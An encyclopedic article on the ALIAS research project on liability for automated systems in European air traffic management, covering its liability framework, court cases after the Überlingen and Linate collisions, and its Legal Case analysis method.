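# Giuseppe Contissa and the ALIAS project on liability for automated systems in aviation

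## The researchers, the project and the liability rules they started from

ALIAS (Addressing Liability Impact of Automated Systems) was a European research project in aviation law that studied who should be liable for an accident when machines do much of the work of keeping aircraft apart. It ran from 2011 to 2016 within SESAR, the European Union's research and development programme for modernising air traffic management (ATM), the services and systems that keep aircraft apart and organise their flow. Giuseppe Contissa and Giovanni Sartor, two Italian scholars of law and computing, did much of the legal work. The project's main product was the Legal Case, a method for finding liability problems in a new system while its engineers can still change the design.

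### The people and the money

Contissa received his doctorate in legal informatics and computer law from Bologna in 2006 and went to the European University Institute (EUI), a research university in Florence, as a postdoctoral fellow in 2010. He stayed on as a researcher until 2016, so he was there for the whole project. As of June 2026, the University of Bologna's *Giuseppe Contissa* page lists him as associate professor of philosophy of law in the Department of Legal Studies and the department's delegate for research.

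Sartor is the senior of the two. His own EUI doctorate, in 1987, was on representing knowledge in legal applications of artificial intelligence. He is a full professor at Bologna and coordinated ALIAS, according to the University of Bologna's *Giovanni Sartor* page. He has also taught part-time at the EUI since 2006, according to the European University Institute's *Giovanni Sartor* page. So the work was largely done in Florence by people with ties to Bologna. The other partner was Deep Blue, a research company in Rome. AIAD's *DEEP BLUE S.r.l*, a profile by the Italian aerospace and defence industry federation, describes the company's staff as specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Paola Lanzi and Patrizia Marti of Deep Blue co-wrote the early papers.

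The money came through Work Package E, SESAR's funding line for long-term research outside its main industrial programme. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management in Europe, ran it on behalf of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the body in charge of SESAR. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), which EUROCONTROL wrote, any organisation could bid in open calls, independent reviewers chose the winners, and a consortium could get €600,000. The EUI led ALIAS with Deep Blue as partner, and they swapped roles for ALIAS II. EUROCONTROL called the connection between these projects and the rest of SESAR an ongoing weakness, which matters for ALIAS because its central aim was to reach designers early.

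The SESAR Joint Undertaking's final report, *ALIAS II* (2016), dates the first phase to 2011–2013 and the second to 2014–2016. Sartor's CV gives 2010–2012 and 2013–2016, perhaps because he counts from the award of the grants. For ALIAS II, the report lists €559,621 for staff effort and €40,250 for other costs, a total just under the €600,000 ceiling. This total is approximate because the individual entries for other costs add up to €50,408 and the last invoice was still open. The plan was for 967 working days at the EUI and 806 at Deep Blue.

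Besides the Legal Case, the project built an online network for people interested in aviation liability, which it launched at its first conference, in Florence in 2012. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reported that the European Commission, the EU's aviation safety agency, manufacturers and staff associations took part in the conference. By 2016 the network had about 230 members, most of them from universities. Law firms and insurers, whom the team had expected to be the most active, were the least represented, and there was less online discussion than the team had hoped. The partnership has continued, and Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Contissa, have since worked on how to certify artificial intelligence and advanced automation in air traffic management, again with SESAR funding.

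### What controllers do now, and what automation changes

Simoncini (2012), in *Air Traffic Management in the Single European Sky*, divides air traffic management into the design of efficient routes through the available airspace, the matching of traffic to capacity, the control of individual flights, and the supply of position information to crews. Liability questions arise most sharply in the control of individual flights. A controller watches a block of airspace on a screen, works out which aircraft will come too close to each other, and tells the crews to climb, turn or slow down. Under the international rules of the air, an aircraft's commander must follow these instructions but keeps ultimate responsibility for the flight, so the controller and the commander both take part in the same decision even without much automation.

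SESAR's planners, looking some thirty years ahead, expected to delegate part of this work to machines. In *Liabilities and automation in aviation*, presented in November 2012, Contissa, Sartor and colleagues write that pilots and controllers would then supervise the systems that direct flights instead of directing flights themselves. They would plan ahead, monitor the systems and step in when something unusual happened. Responsibility may also shift during a flight, for example when a controller hands the task of keeping a safe distance to the crew or to a technical system.

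This makes it harder to answer the lawyer's usual question of what the person at the controls did wrong. A supervisor's mistake tends to be an omission, such as failing to notice that the machine was wrong or noticing too late, though she may also override it when it was right. Whether any of this amounts to negligence depends on what the system showed her and how much she was trained to trust it, both of which other people decided.

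### Five kinds of liability and four classes of actor

A single accident can lead to several legal processes at once, and Contissa and colleagues distinguish five kinds of liability. Suppose a controller clears two aircraft to the same altitude. A prosecutor may charge him with a crime (criminal liability). Injured passengers may claim compensation (civil liability). An airline may sue the supplier of a faulty radio for breach of its sales agreement (contractual liability). A regulator may fine someone for breaking a rule, or withdraw a licence (administrative liability). The controller's employer may reprimand or dismiss him (disciplinary liability).

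Civil liability can rest on different grounds. Under fault liability, the victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires compensation without proof of fault. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for the faults of its employees. Product liability makes a producer pay for damage caused by a defect in design, manufacture or warnings. Contissa and colleagues treat product liability as a kind of strict liability with extra excuses, especially for design failures.

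They then sort the possible defendants into classes:

| Class | Who belongs to it | What they can face |
|---|---|---|
| Individual operators | Pilots, controllers, managers | Criminal charges, including manslaughter through negligence; civil claims for fault; discipline |
| Service providers | Airlines, air navigation service providers (the organisations that employ controllers), airports, aviation authorities | Strict and vicarious liability; corporate criminal liability in a few legal systems |
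| Supporting providers | Manufacturers, maintenance firms, standard-setters, states | Contract claims from customers; product liability to injured third parties (manufacturers); negligence (maintenance firms); usually only recklessness (standard-setters); mismanagement of airspace (states, though lawyers dispute this) |
| Insurers | Companies that cover a party's own losses, or its debts to others | Payment under the policy |

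Liability depends heavily on whether the party is a person or an organisation. As a rule, only people face criminal charges, and they are liable in civil law only if they were at fault, while organisations are often liable without fault. In many legal systems, an employed pilot or controller pays victims little or nothing unless he was reckless, because the claim goes to the employer.

The 1999 Montréal Convention governs airlines' liability to passengers on international flights. When Contissa (2011) described the rules in *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management*, airlines were strictly liable for death or injury up to 113,100 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit of account). They could avoid liability above that sum by proving that they had not been negligent or that a third party was to blame. No convention gave victims a comparable claim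 against the air navigation service provider, so they had to rely on national law.

National law is harder to apply when one state lets a foreign provider control part of its airspace. Simoncini describes three competing doctrines about who is liable: the state where the damage happened, regardless of who controlled the traffic; the state that supplies the service; or the foreign provider, with the delegating state as a fallback. EUROCONTROL's model agreements put liability on the state that supplies the service, while European regulation left the choice to the states concerned. German courts faced the problem after two aircraft under Swiss control collided over Überlingen in 2002.

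A party that compensates victims can often recover some of the money from others who helped cause the damage, which lawyers call recourse. Suppose an airline pays €10 million to the families of passengers killed in a collision, and a court attributes 50% of the cause to the air navigation service provider, 30% to the manufacturer of a cockpit warning device, and 20% to the airline's own crew. With full recourse, the airline recovers €5 million from the provider and €3 million from the manufacturer, and bears the remaining €2 million. If the airline bought the device under a contract that limits the manufacturer's liability to €1 million, the airline bears €4 million instead, though the families receive the same sum.

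### The thesis that liability shifts

In his 2011 working paper, written during his fellowship in Florence, Contissa starts from the observation that the law of the time placed liability mainly on pilots and controllers. He asks how far automation may shift liability to manufacturers, system developers and organisations, how to manage that shift, and whether it requires new law or self-regulation and contracts would be enough.

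The argument for holding manufacturers liable centres on software. Every automated system depends on it, and testing cannot find every defect. Developers therefore write strong limits on liability into their contracts and licences, but those limits do not bind an injured passenger, who never agreed to them. Contissa's closest precedent is a group of American cases about aeronautical charts. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, the data on an approach chart for Las Vegas were correct, but the graphics departed radically from the layout of the company's other charts and conflicted with the words and numbers. The trial judge found the chart unreasonably dangerous and defective. By analogy, a controller's display that presents correct information badly would also be a defective product. Contissa notes the objection that this sort of strict liability may burden software producers so heavily that useful programs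 never appear. He also notes that product liability may not apply where a company supplies software as a service.

Contissa compares an organisation that uses an autonomous system to an employer. An employer is liable for an employee's faults, even those it did not foresee, because it chose to have the work done that way. A provider that chooses to rely on a machine's judgement would be liable for the results for the same reason. This analogy would make the air navigation service provider or the airline liable, whereas the chart cases point to the manufacturer. The paper does not settle how to divide a loss between the manufacturer and these organisations.

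The financial shift would probably be smaller than the phrase "from operators to manufacturers" suggests. Employers already pay most of what victims receive, so automation would mainly change how employers and manufacturers split that cost through recourse and product claims. The change could be larger in criminal law. Prosecutors usually need a human defendant, and if the controller was only watching a machine, they may look instead at the managers who bought it and decided how to use it. Contissa presents all this as a legal argument about where liability was heading, and the paper includes no count of judgments to show that it was already shifting.

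Contissa treats air traffic management as a socio-technical system, in which people, organisations, rules and machines produce a result together, and the allocation of liability as one of the controls on that system. Liability already serves to compensate and punish through courts and contracts, and he wants designers and regulators to use it to prevent accidents as well. They would identify each person's and machine's tasks, set the expected performance for each task, distinguish kinds of error, and attach a suitable sanction or safety incentive to each kind.

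### When the threat of liability makes flying safer

Contissa took this further with Marta Simoncini, who held the same Florence fellowship a year after him. In *Against the Failures of Risk Regulation*, Simoncini and Contissa (2013) build on her 2012 paper to examine what happens when preventive rules fail. Regulators set safety standards at a level of risk they consider acceptable, so some accidents can happen even if everybody complies. Liability passes the remaining loss to the parties best able to spread it. The prospect of paying also gives those parties a reason to make the preventive measures work.

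This is standard law and economics, but it holds only if the party that pays can reduce the risk and knows beforehand that it will have to pay. An air navigation service provider can do a lot to reduce the risk, since it decides on staffing, training and equipment. A manufacturer can also reduce it, for example by rewriting a confusing manual. A controller on shift can do much less about causes outside the control room. Insurance weakens the effect, because a fully insured provider bears the cost of an accident mainly through its premiums.

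Simoncini adds that a badly balanced rule can increase harm. A provider that has followed every standard is in principle not to blame, so fault liability gives it no reason to do more. The damage from an air disaster can also exceed the means of any one insurer, so the loss would have to be shared through a pool of insurers or a public scheme. She also argues that uncertainty about liability may keep safer equipment out of use. Her example is technology that would automatically control the risk of collision between aircraft on the same course, which she says is absent from civil aviation because the liability framework is unclear. That may be right, but she does not rule out cost or certification as the obstacle.

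Near misses, in which nobody is hurt, raise a different problem. *Liability and automation* (Marti, Lanzi and colleagues, 2011), the project's first paper, listed among its opening questions how to provide for accountability "while promoting safety", and near misses bring those two aims into conflict. Contissa and colleagues count them among the events that can give rise to liability. Often only the controller or the crew knows how a near miss came about. If reporting it can lead to prosecution or the loss of a licence or job, the sensible choice is to say nothing, and the provider never hears about a fault that may kill people next time.

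As a partial answer, Contissa separates unintentional rule violations from reckless behaviour and intentional violations, and calls for sanctions to match. If an honest slip brings no punishment, a controller can report it safely. People in aviation call this a just culture, and a version of it later became law in the EU's Regulation 376/2014 on incident reporting. The weakness is that after a fatal crash, the errors are sorted by a prosecutor who already knows the outcome. Contissa and colleagues themselves say that negligence is enough for a manslaughter charge, so a slip that a controller could otherwise report safely may be a crime if two aircraft collide.

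For organisations, the basis of liability probably matters more than the amount. Where victims must prove fault, incident reports are evidence that managers knew of a danger and did nothing, so a cautious legal department will prefer not to have them. A provider under strict liability pays whether or not it was at fault, so it has less to lose from collecting reports and something to gain from acting on them. This favours making organisations pay without proof of fault and keeping criminal punishment for recklessness and intent. The argument still needs evidence, since Contissa's paper gives no figures on how often controllers report incidents under different rules.

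## Three accidents analysed: Überlingen, Linate and a hypothetical remotely piloted aircraft

The ALIAS team applied these rules to real accidents, taking each possible defendant in turn, and then to an accident they invented. Their 2012 paper covers the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002 and the runway collision at Milan's Linate airport in 2001. Überlingen is more useful for studying automation, because an automated system gave one of the conflicting orders and its makers were taken to court. Contissa (2017) returns to Überlingen in *Automation and liability*, analysing one of the lawsuits that followed.

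### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 of the Russian company Bashkirian Airlines, flying from Moscow to Barcelona, collided with a DHL Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were over southern Germany, in airspace that the Swiss air navigation service provider, Skyguide, controlled from Zürich. The collision killed all 69 people on the Tupolev, most of them children and young people, and the freighter's two pilots.

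Both aircraft carried TCAS, an on-board system that warns crews of a possible collision and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate, so one crew should get "climb" and the other "descend". If a crew does not comply and the aircraft stay on a collision course, TCAS is supposed to issue a reversal, which swaps the two instructions.

Rodríguez Fernández (2015), in *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*, sets out the sequence from the facts that a Barcelona court accepted as proved:

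- 21:34:42: TCAS warns both crews of traffic.
- 21:34:56: The DHL crew receives "descend" and the Tupolev crew "climb".
- 21:34:59: The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend, and they start down.
- 21:35:10: TCAS tells the DHL crew to descend faster, and they do.
- 21:35:24: TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster.
- 21:35:32: The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet.

Accounts differ on when the controller first gave his order. *Accidentes aéreos y forum non conveniens* (Hernández Rodríguez, 2012) and the Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015) both place it just before the resolution advisory. This is compatible with the other accounts if he gave the order twice. If the first order came before the advisory, the Tupolev crew already had an instruction from the controller when TCAS issued a contradictory one. The controller also wrongly told them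 that there was an aircraft at their two o'clock. Their TCAS display showed the DHL aircraft in a different position and at another altitude, so they had reason to think that he could see a second aircraft that TCAS could not detect.

The DHL cargo crew obeyed TCAS, and the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller. Contissa and colleagues report the reverse. This is an unfortunate slip for a project on automation, because the crew that went against its instructions was the one that trusted the controller over TCAS.

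The controller was working alone across several screens, with faulty communication systems, and noticed the conflict less than a minute before the impact. The German accident investigators named his late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as the immediate causes. They identified Skyguide's shortage of controllers at night as an underlying cause, along with incomplete and partly contradictory rules for using TCAS. Those rules came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines.

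### What the courts decided

| Actor | Proceedings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skyguide's managers | Criminal trial in Bülach, Switzerland, 2007 | Three guilty of negligent homicide, with suspended one-year sentences |
| Skyguide's other staff | Same trial | Suspended financial penalty for a technical project leader; four acquittals |
| Skyguide | Compensation fund, 2003; Swiss courts, 2010 and 2011 | Settlements with most families; no increase for the Russian relatives who sued for more |
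| Bashkirian Airlines | Spanish courts, final ruling 2011 | $20,400 per victim without proof of fault; no award above that cap |
| Germany | District Court of Konstanz, 2006 | Liable to Bashkirian Airlines for Skyguide's failings; appeal still open in June 2012 |
| Honeywell and ACSS, makers of TCAS | Spanish courts, 2010 to 2015 | Liable for a defective product; ACSS's damages halved in the final ruling |

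The controller who instructed the two flights died before the criminal trial. A relative of some of the victims killed him in February 2004, according to *The Überlingen Case*, a EUROCONTROL presentation by Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012), and prosecutors did not charge the eight Skyguide employees until August 2006. Contissa and colleagues also mistakenly report that he stood trial in 2007 and was acquitted. They may have confused him with one of the four employees whom the court did acquit.

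This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Contissa and colleagues present the verdict as a rare case in which judges blamed the organisation rather than the last person in the chain. The judges did convict the managers for failing to staff the workstations properly at all hours and for tolerating, for years, a single controller running two workstations on quiet nights. Starrantino and Finocchiaro likewise see a shift of criminal blame towards management. But the judges never had to choose between the managers and the controller, and they might well have convicted him too if he had lived.

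The airline's case went roughly as the rules would predict. The airline was strictly liable for a fixed sum under the Warsaw Convention, the forerunner of the Montréal Convention. The families asked for $100,000 per victim and had to show gross negligence to recover more than the cap. The Spanish courts found that the pilots had not been negligent.

The Konstanz court found that Germany had never validly handed the airspace over to Switzerland, because the letters of agreement covered only technical arrangements and their signatories had no authority to bind either state. Germany was therefore liable for the conduct of the Swiss controllers and Skyguide's management. It also had to cover claims by others against the airline, including any recourse claim from Honeywell. Had that ruling stood, the German state could have ended up paying some of Honeywell's damages through the airline, which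 had gone bankrupt.

### The case against the makers of TCAS

The families first sued in the United States, where damages tend to be higher. In 2005 a federal court in New Jersey declined the case under *forum non conveniens*, which lets a judge send a dispute to a more suitable court abroad. Spanish courts were already hearing the claim against the airline, and most witnesses were in Europe. So in April 2007 the relatives of 30 of the dead sued Honeywell and ACSS in Barcelona.

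The companies argued that German law applied because the accident happened in Germany. In a Spanish court, a party that relies on foreign law must prove the content of that law. The families had not proved German law, so the companies argued that the claim should fail. The judges instead followed the 1973 Hague Convention on product liability and applied the law of each company's home state, which was New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS.

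The companies also argued that TCAS had created no danger and had at worst failed to be useful, which did not make it defective. The Tribunal Supremo rejected this. It held that when a product exists to prevent harm, the manufacturer is liable for a defect that stops it from doing so, even if somebody else created the danger. The court's reasoning matters beyond TCAS because much of the automation in aviation is there to catch other people's mistakes.

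The families alleged three defects, and each court saw them differently:

| Alleged defect | Trial court, 2010 | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS did not reverse its instructions although the conditions for a reversal were present | Not proved | Proved | Finding stands, as a manufacturing defect |
| The software lacked a correction that the makers knew about | Not proved | Proved, as a design defect | Makers excused |
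| The pilot's guide did not make clear that TCAS has priority over the controller | Proved | Proved | Finding stands |

In 2010 the trial court awarded $10,459,810.50, an average of $348,660.35 for each death. ACSS owed $6,723,639.45 of this and Honeywell $3,736,171.05. The judge attributed 60% of the fault to the control centre, 20% to the Tupolev's pilot and 20% to the makers. Under Arizona law, which applied to ACSS, a defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, even if the others at fault are not in court. New Jersey law, which applied to Honeywell, divides the fault only among the parties being sued. For the financial support lost through one passenger's death, Honeywell therefore owed $125,813.25 and ACSS a fifth of that, $25,162.65. But Arizona law also compensates relatives for grief and lost companionship, which added at least $196,441 per death to ACSS's bill, so ACSS owed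 more than Honeywell despite the more favourable rule on fault.

Contissa and colleagues report that the 2010 award was under appeal as of June 2012, but the appeal court had already ruled on 7 May. It accepted all three defects and held the makers solely responsible, reasoning that a working reversal would have prevented the collision whatever anyone else had done. It valued most of the deaths at $3 million each. The sums it ordered total $47.5 million against ACSS and $18.5 million against Honeywell, which had already settled with the families of 18 of the 30 victims. Starrantino and Finocchiaro concluded that American manufacturers could no longer count on paying less by having a case moved to Europe.

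The Tribunal Supremo gave the final ruling on 13 January 2015 and changed two things. First, it overturned the finding of a design defect. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its instructions only if the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in height, a condition meant partly to prevent repeated reversals. Engineers had proposed a correction in 2000. Because that correction was already known, the makers lost on the state-of-the-art defence, that their design matched the best knowledge available at the time. They won on the regulatory compliance defence, that they had followed a mandatory standard, because the US Federal Aviation Administration prescribed the reversal logic in detail and no manufacturer could sell a unit with different logic. The regulator approved an improved form of the correction only in April 2009, almost seven years after the crash.

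Second, the court named the Zürich control centre as a joint cause. Air traffic control and TCAS were both supposed to prevent the collision, and either could have done so had it worked. The court therefore put half the blame on Zürich and halved ACSS's damages, to $23.75 million by the figures above. Honeywell's stayed at $18.5 million because New Jersey law did not reduce damages for the fault of a party absent from the case. Even without interest or Honeywell's settlements, the two companies owed about four times the original award.

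The finding of a manufacturing defect is the weakest part of this result. It depends on the appeal court's view that the conditions for a reversal were present. If the 100-foot condition had blocked the reversal, the units would have behaved as the approved design required, and there would have been no manufacturing defect. The makers called the appeal court's view a plain error, but the Supreme Court, which does not normally rehear the facts, let it stand. The finding on the pilot's guide is stronger, since all three courts agreed on it.

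Schebesta (2017), in *Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation*, argues that the court increased manufacturers' risk by reading "defect" broadly and reduced it by accepting the regulatory compliance defence for technology certified to a mandatory standard. She thinks American and European product liability law would probably have led to similar results. She worries most that the defence may leave a gap, because standard-setters and certifiers make design choices for which victims cannot hold them liable, while the manufacturer who carried out those choices is excused.

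The gap made little difference to these families, because the other two defects were enough to keep the manufacturers liable. It would matter much more where a flawed standard was the only defect. Contissa and colleagues leave narrow grounds for a claim against a standard-setter, which they think may be liable for recklessness, but nobody brought such a claim after Überlingen. Emanuilov (2017), in *Autonomous Systems in Aviation*, doubts that makers of systems that adapt in use could rely on the defence, because certification assumes that engineers can specify a system's correct behaviour completely before it enters service. His concern that manufacturers would lose a defence is compatible with Schebesta's concern that victims would lose a defendant, because the two can apply to different products.

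### Linate and the four kinds of failure

At Linate, on 8 October 2001, the pilot of a Cessna business jet took the wrong taxiway in fog and crossed the runway as a Scandinavian Airlines jet was about to take off. The collision killed all 114 people on the two aircraft and four on the ground. The airport had no working ground radar and no proper procedure to use in its place. Markings and signals were in poor condition, and the taxiway had no stop bar where it met the runway.

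The Linate controller was alive to stand trial, and the Milan court sentenced him to eight years in prison for failing to establish where the Cessna was and letting it onto the runway. The court also sentenced the airport director to eight years and the former head of the air navigation service provider to six and a half. On appeal, the airport director and the former head of the aviation authority were acquitted, while the controller's conviction stood. A general pardon later took three years off the remaining sentences. The charts on board the Cessna did not match the markings on the ground, but the judges did not think this had contributed to the accident, so the chart-maker did not face the kind of liability that Contissa had drawn from the American cases.

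From the two disasters Contissa and colleagues derive four kinds of failure. They begin from the idea, well established in accident research, that no single failure is enough to cause such a disaster. An active error, meaning a human act or technical malfunction directly linked to the accident, sets it off. The error does its damage only because of latent conditions, weaknesses in equipment or organisation that lay unnoticed until then. Each can be human or organisational on the one hand and technical on the other:

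- Organisational latent conditions include understaffing, poor training and tolerance of bad habits, such as Skyguide's single controller at night.
- Technical latent conditions include missing equipment, poor maintenance and design defects, such as the absent radar at Linate.
- Human active errors include misunderstood messages and wrong procedures, such as the Linate controller's failure to establish the Cessna's position.
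- Technical active errors include malfunctions of safety devices, such as the missing reversal at Überlingen if the Spanish courts were right about it.

The failures contribute to one another. Managers who do not replace a radar create a technical weakness that makes it easier for a controller to lose track of an aircraft. The paper's classification of failures is imprecise in places. For example, it counts switched-off communication devices at Überlingen as an active error, though they fit the definition of a latent condition at least as well.

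The lawyers identified who might be liable for each type of failure. The operator and the employer may be liable for a human active error; the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and whoever managed the maintenance for a technical active error; and the managers in charge and their employer for an organisational latent condition. Contissa and colleagues add that nobody seems to be liable when a bad practice grew out of everybody's habits and no particular person was responsible for the organisation.

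Surprisingly, they give no matching list for technical latent conditions. The one defect that every Spanish court accepted, an unclear pilot's guide, was such a condition, because it had no effect until two orders conflicted.

### The aircraft that landed itself

The hypothetical case is set in a future where remotely piloted aircraft, flown from ground stations, share the sky with ordinary traffic. One of them is carrying cargo to an airport. Its onboard system detects other aircraft and proposes a way round them. If the remote pilot does not answer in time, the system carries out the manoeuvre itself.

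Near the destination, the command link fails in one direction, so the pilot still receives data from the aircraft but can no longer steer it. His backup station is out of range. He tells the air traffic controller. Both men expect the aircraft to avoid traffic and land by itself, but the controller moves other traffic away to be safe, and the tower sets aside a runway. The aircraft touches down perfectly but fails to slow down, runs off the runway and hits an airport building.

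Under ICAO's guidance, the remote pilot has ultimate responsibility for the flight. Contissa and colleagues think he could still escape liability by proving that he handled the failure without negligence, above all by reporting it at once. The controller is also safe from liability, because he did not rely on the automation alone. They argue that if he had left the other traffic where it was, he could have faced a charge of negligence for trusting the technology too much or underestimating the problem, even though he could not control the remotely piloted aircraft.

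That argument needs a qualification, because the aircraft would have hit the building even if the controller had not cleared the sky. His misplaced trust would matter to a claim for damages only if it had caused harm, such as a collision with an airliner he had failed to move. The scenario also seems hard to reconcile with Überlingen, where the safe course was to obey the machine. A supervisor may be at fault for trusting automation too little or too much, and the paper gives no test for how much trust is reasonable.

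Who pays for the building depends mostly on why the aircraft did not slow down. If poor maintenance caused the failure, the maintenance firm may be liable for negligence or breach of contract. If the aircraft had a defect that the buyer did not know about, the seller or manufacturer may be liable for failing to warn of it. A warning might have persuaded the owner to ground the aircraft or choose a longer runway, although it could not have helped a pilot without a command link to brake.

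If nobody can find a defect, whoever was in control of the aircraft is liable for the loss under the rules for dangerous activities. That is normally the company that owns the aircraft, unless it had handed over control. The air navigation service provider would have to pay for an error by its controller, but the controller in this scenario made none. Contissa and colleagues note that liability insurance already cost notably more for unmanned aircraft than for manned ones, and that this could hold the technology back.

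The harder problem is classifying the aircraft at the moment of the crash. ICAO's framework covered remotely piloted aircraft but not autonomous ones, which ICAO did not expect to join civil traffic in the foreseeable future. When the link failed in mid-flight, the remotely piloted aircraft in effect became autonomous, and its pilot, though still formally responsible, could only watch. The paper applies the existing rules anyway and leaves open whether they need to change for such cases.

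## The Legal Case method and its trials on new aviation technology

The ALIAS team wanted lawyers to analyse liability while engineers were still designing a system, because an analysis after a crash comes too late to change the design. They called this approach "design according to liabilities". In their final report for the SESAR Joint Undertaking, they describe liability as a property of an air traffic management system, much like safety, because it affects whether the organisations and people involved will accept the system. They argue that liability problems are easier, cheaper and less controversial to solve during design than after the system enters service.

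Sartor, Contissa and colleagues (2013) released the first version of the Legal Case, their method for addressing liability for automated systems in aviation, in *The legal case*. They described two ways to use it. In proactive use, a lawyer joins the team developing a new technology. In retroactive use, the lawyer examines a technology already in service, for example as part of an accident investigation. Redesign is usually expensive by then, so the remedies are more likely to be contracts, insurance and new procedures.

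The lawyer, whom the team calls the Legal Analyst, needs to know aviation and liability law but relies on engineers and human factors specialists for the rest. The results go to the people who decide whether to invest in the system.

### The four steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the context | A description of the system or accident; safety and human performance reports, if they exist | The level of automation, each person's responsibilities, and a list of possible failures |
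| Identify liability issues | The list of failures; the relevant law | The liabilities each actor may face, with arguments for and against |
| Perform the legal analysis | Those liabilities; the actors' views on whether they are acceptable | Legal design measures, meaning changes that alter who bears a liability |
| Report the results | The findings of the earlier steps | A final report with recommendations |

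The first step uses the Level of Automation Taxonomy, a scale that human factors researchers had developed for SESAR. It divides work into gathering and analysing information, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The analyst records how much of each task the machine performs. TCAS, for example, detects the other aircraft and chooses a manoeuvre, but the pilot normally flies it. The remotely piloted aircraft in the team's hypothetical accident was more automated, because it flew the manoeuvre itself if the pilot did not respond in time. A companion table lists the responsibilities of each user, developer and manager.

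EUROCONTROL already had a Safety Case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The hazards that safety engineers identify in it can go straight into the Legal Case. Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2013) write in *Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM* that the analyst can also start without a Safety Case, and that the safety engineers can use the legal findings later.

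In the last step, the analyst presents the results to everyone involved. If they agree, the new allocation of liability goes into the system's documentation and their contracts. If they disagree, they can try different legal measures, divide the tasks differently or change how they deploy the technology. Contissa and colleagues give no rule for resolving a lasting disagreement, which seems likely because reducing one party's liability often increases another's.

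### From a failure to a possible defendant

The analyst works with four sets of diagrams, called maps. A failures map is a tree whose main branches are the four kinds of failure the team identified in the Überlingen and Linate accidents. Each branch divides into more specific failures, such as a lack of maintenance on a safety device, and the project team checks which could happen in the new system.

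A legal risk map connects each kind of failure to the liabilities it may cause. It includes possible defendants for technical latent conditions, which the 2012 paper did not list. For example, if a TCAS processor is too weak to update its advisories in time, the manufacturer could face product liability, and the organisations and managers involved could also be liable. If a remotely piloted aircraft's avoidance software malfunctions because nobody tested it adequately, the user, the maintenance firm and the developer could all be liable. Other maps start from the damage, because the rules also depend on who suffered it, where, and how large the claim is.

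The classification is still imprecise in places. Contissa and colleagues classify malfunctioning safety devices as latent conditions, although their definition of active errors includes the malfunction of a hardware component. An analyst who follows the wrong branch could overlook a defendant, though probably not the manufacturer, since both branches lead to it.

The legal risk map only shows who might be liable. The analyst tests each possibility with a legal analysis map, which sets out the arguments for liability, the counterarguments, the replies to those, and so on. The team prepared such maps for several types of liability, including individual, enterprise, manufacturer and air carrier liability. A legal design map has the same structure, but the analyst uses it to see how a proposed measure would change the outcome.

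### One argument worked through

Suppose an air navigation service provider buys software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software misses a conflict and two aircraft collide. The analyst first asks whether the law treats the software as a product or a service, because product liability may not apply to a service. If it is a product, the argument could run as follows:

1. The producer is liable because the design was unreasonably dangerous, and therefore defective.
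2. The producer raises the state-of-the-art defence: the design met the relevant requirements and matched the best knowledge available at the time.
3. The provider replies that the producer agreed in the sales contract to be strictly liable for software defects, so it cannot use that defence.

Nothing on the map defeats the third argument, so the second fails and the first stands. Under the contract clause, the fact that the design matched the best knowledge available has no legal effect. Argumentation theorists call this kind of attack an undercutter. A rebuttal would instead give a reason for the opposite conclusion, such as evidence that the design was out of date. If the producer later found a reason why the clause was invalid, the analyst would add it as a fourth argument and the result would change again. The team considered using software to work out which arguments succeed.

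The clause binds only the producer and the buyer. The producer could normally still raise the state-of-the-art defence against relatives of a dead passenger who sued it directly. If they sued the provider instead, the provider could recover from the producer what it paid them. Without the clause, the provider might have to bear the whole loss.

The product liability map also includes the regulatory compliance defence, with the warning that meeting a standard does not by itself excuse a producer. The Spanish Supreme Court accepted that defence for the TCAS reversal logic, so an analyst would also have to ask whether a standard left the producer any choice. The ALIAS team acknowledged in 2016 that the method would need updating as the law changed.

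### Measures that change who pays

Contissa and colleagues distinguish measures that mitigate, enhance or displace liability. A manufacturer can mitigate its liability by rewriting a confusing pilot's guide, which removes a ground for claims. A contract can enhance a producer's liability by taking away a defence. Liability is displaced when someone else, such as an insurer, agrees to bear the loss. These categories overlap. The software clause, for example, enhances the producer's liability and so displaces a loss from the provider.

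The stated aim is an allocation of liability that all the stakeholders find acceptable. Such an allocation may not be the one that best prevents accidents or compensates victims. For example, a manufacturer and a provider might agree on a low cap for claims between them, even if the cap left the manufacturer with little reason to improve its product. Passengers have no part in that negotiation, though they keep their own claims.

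### The trials

ALIAS II tested the method on two technologies, remotely piloted aircraft and ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems designed to succeed TCAS. The team chose them for their maturity, their likely effect on liability, the state of European law, and the results it expected from the method. The last criterion makes the trials less demanding because it favours technologies on which the method was expected to do well.

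For each technology, the team formed a user group of experts working on it, one of whom was the main contact. The experts represented the future users of the results, while the ALIAS team ran the analysis. The team later interviewed other experts to get more general comments on the method.

The ACAS X trial dealt with an open design question. TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft by sending a signal to its transponder and timing the reply. With ADS-B, each aircraft broadcasts its own position, usually from satellite navigation, and others receive it. If ADS-B is the only source, the collision avoidance system depends on the accuracy of the other aircraft's equipment. ICAO found that jumps in ADS-B positions sometimes led existing TCAS units to issue false resolution advisories.

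The version of ACAS X for commercial aircraft has one module that tracks nearby traffic and another that uses those tracks to choose a manoeuvre, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Avoiding airborne collisions by improving surveillance data in the cockpit*. The second module could therefore work perfectly and still choose the wrong manoeuvre if another aircraft broadcast the wrong position. The fault might then lie with that other aircraft's owner or maintenance firm, neither of which has a contract with the people on board the aircraft that manoeuvred.

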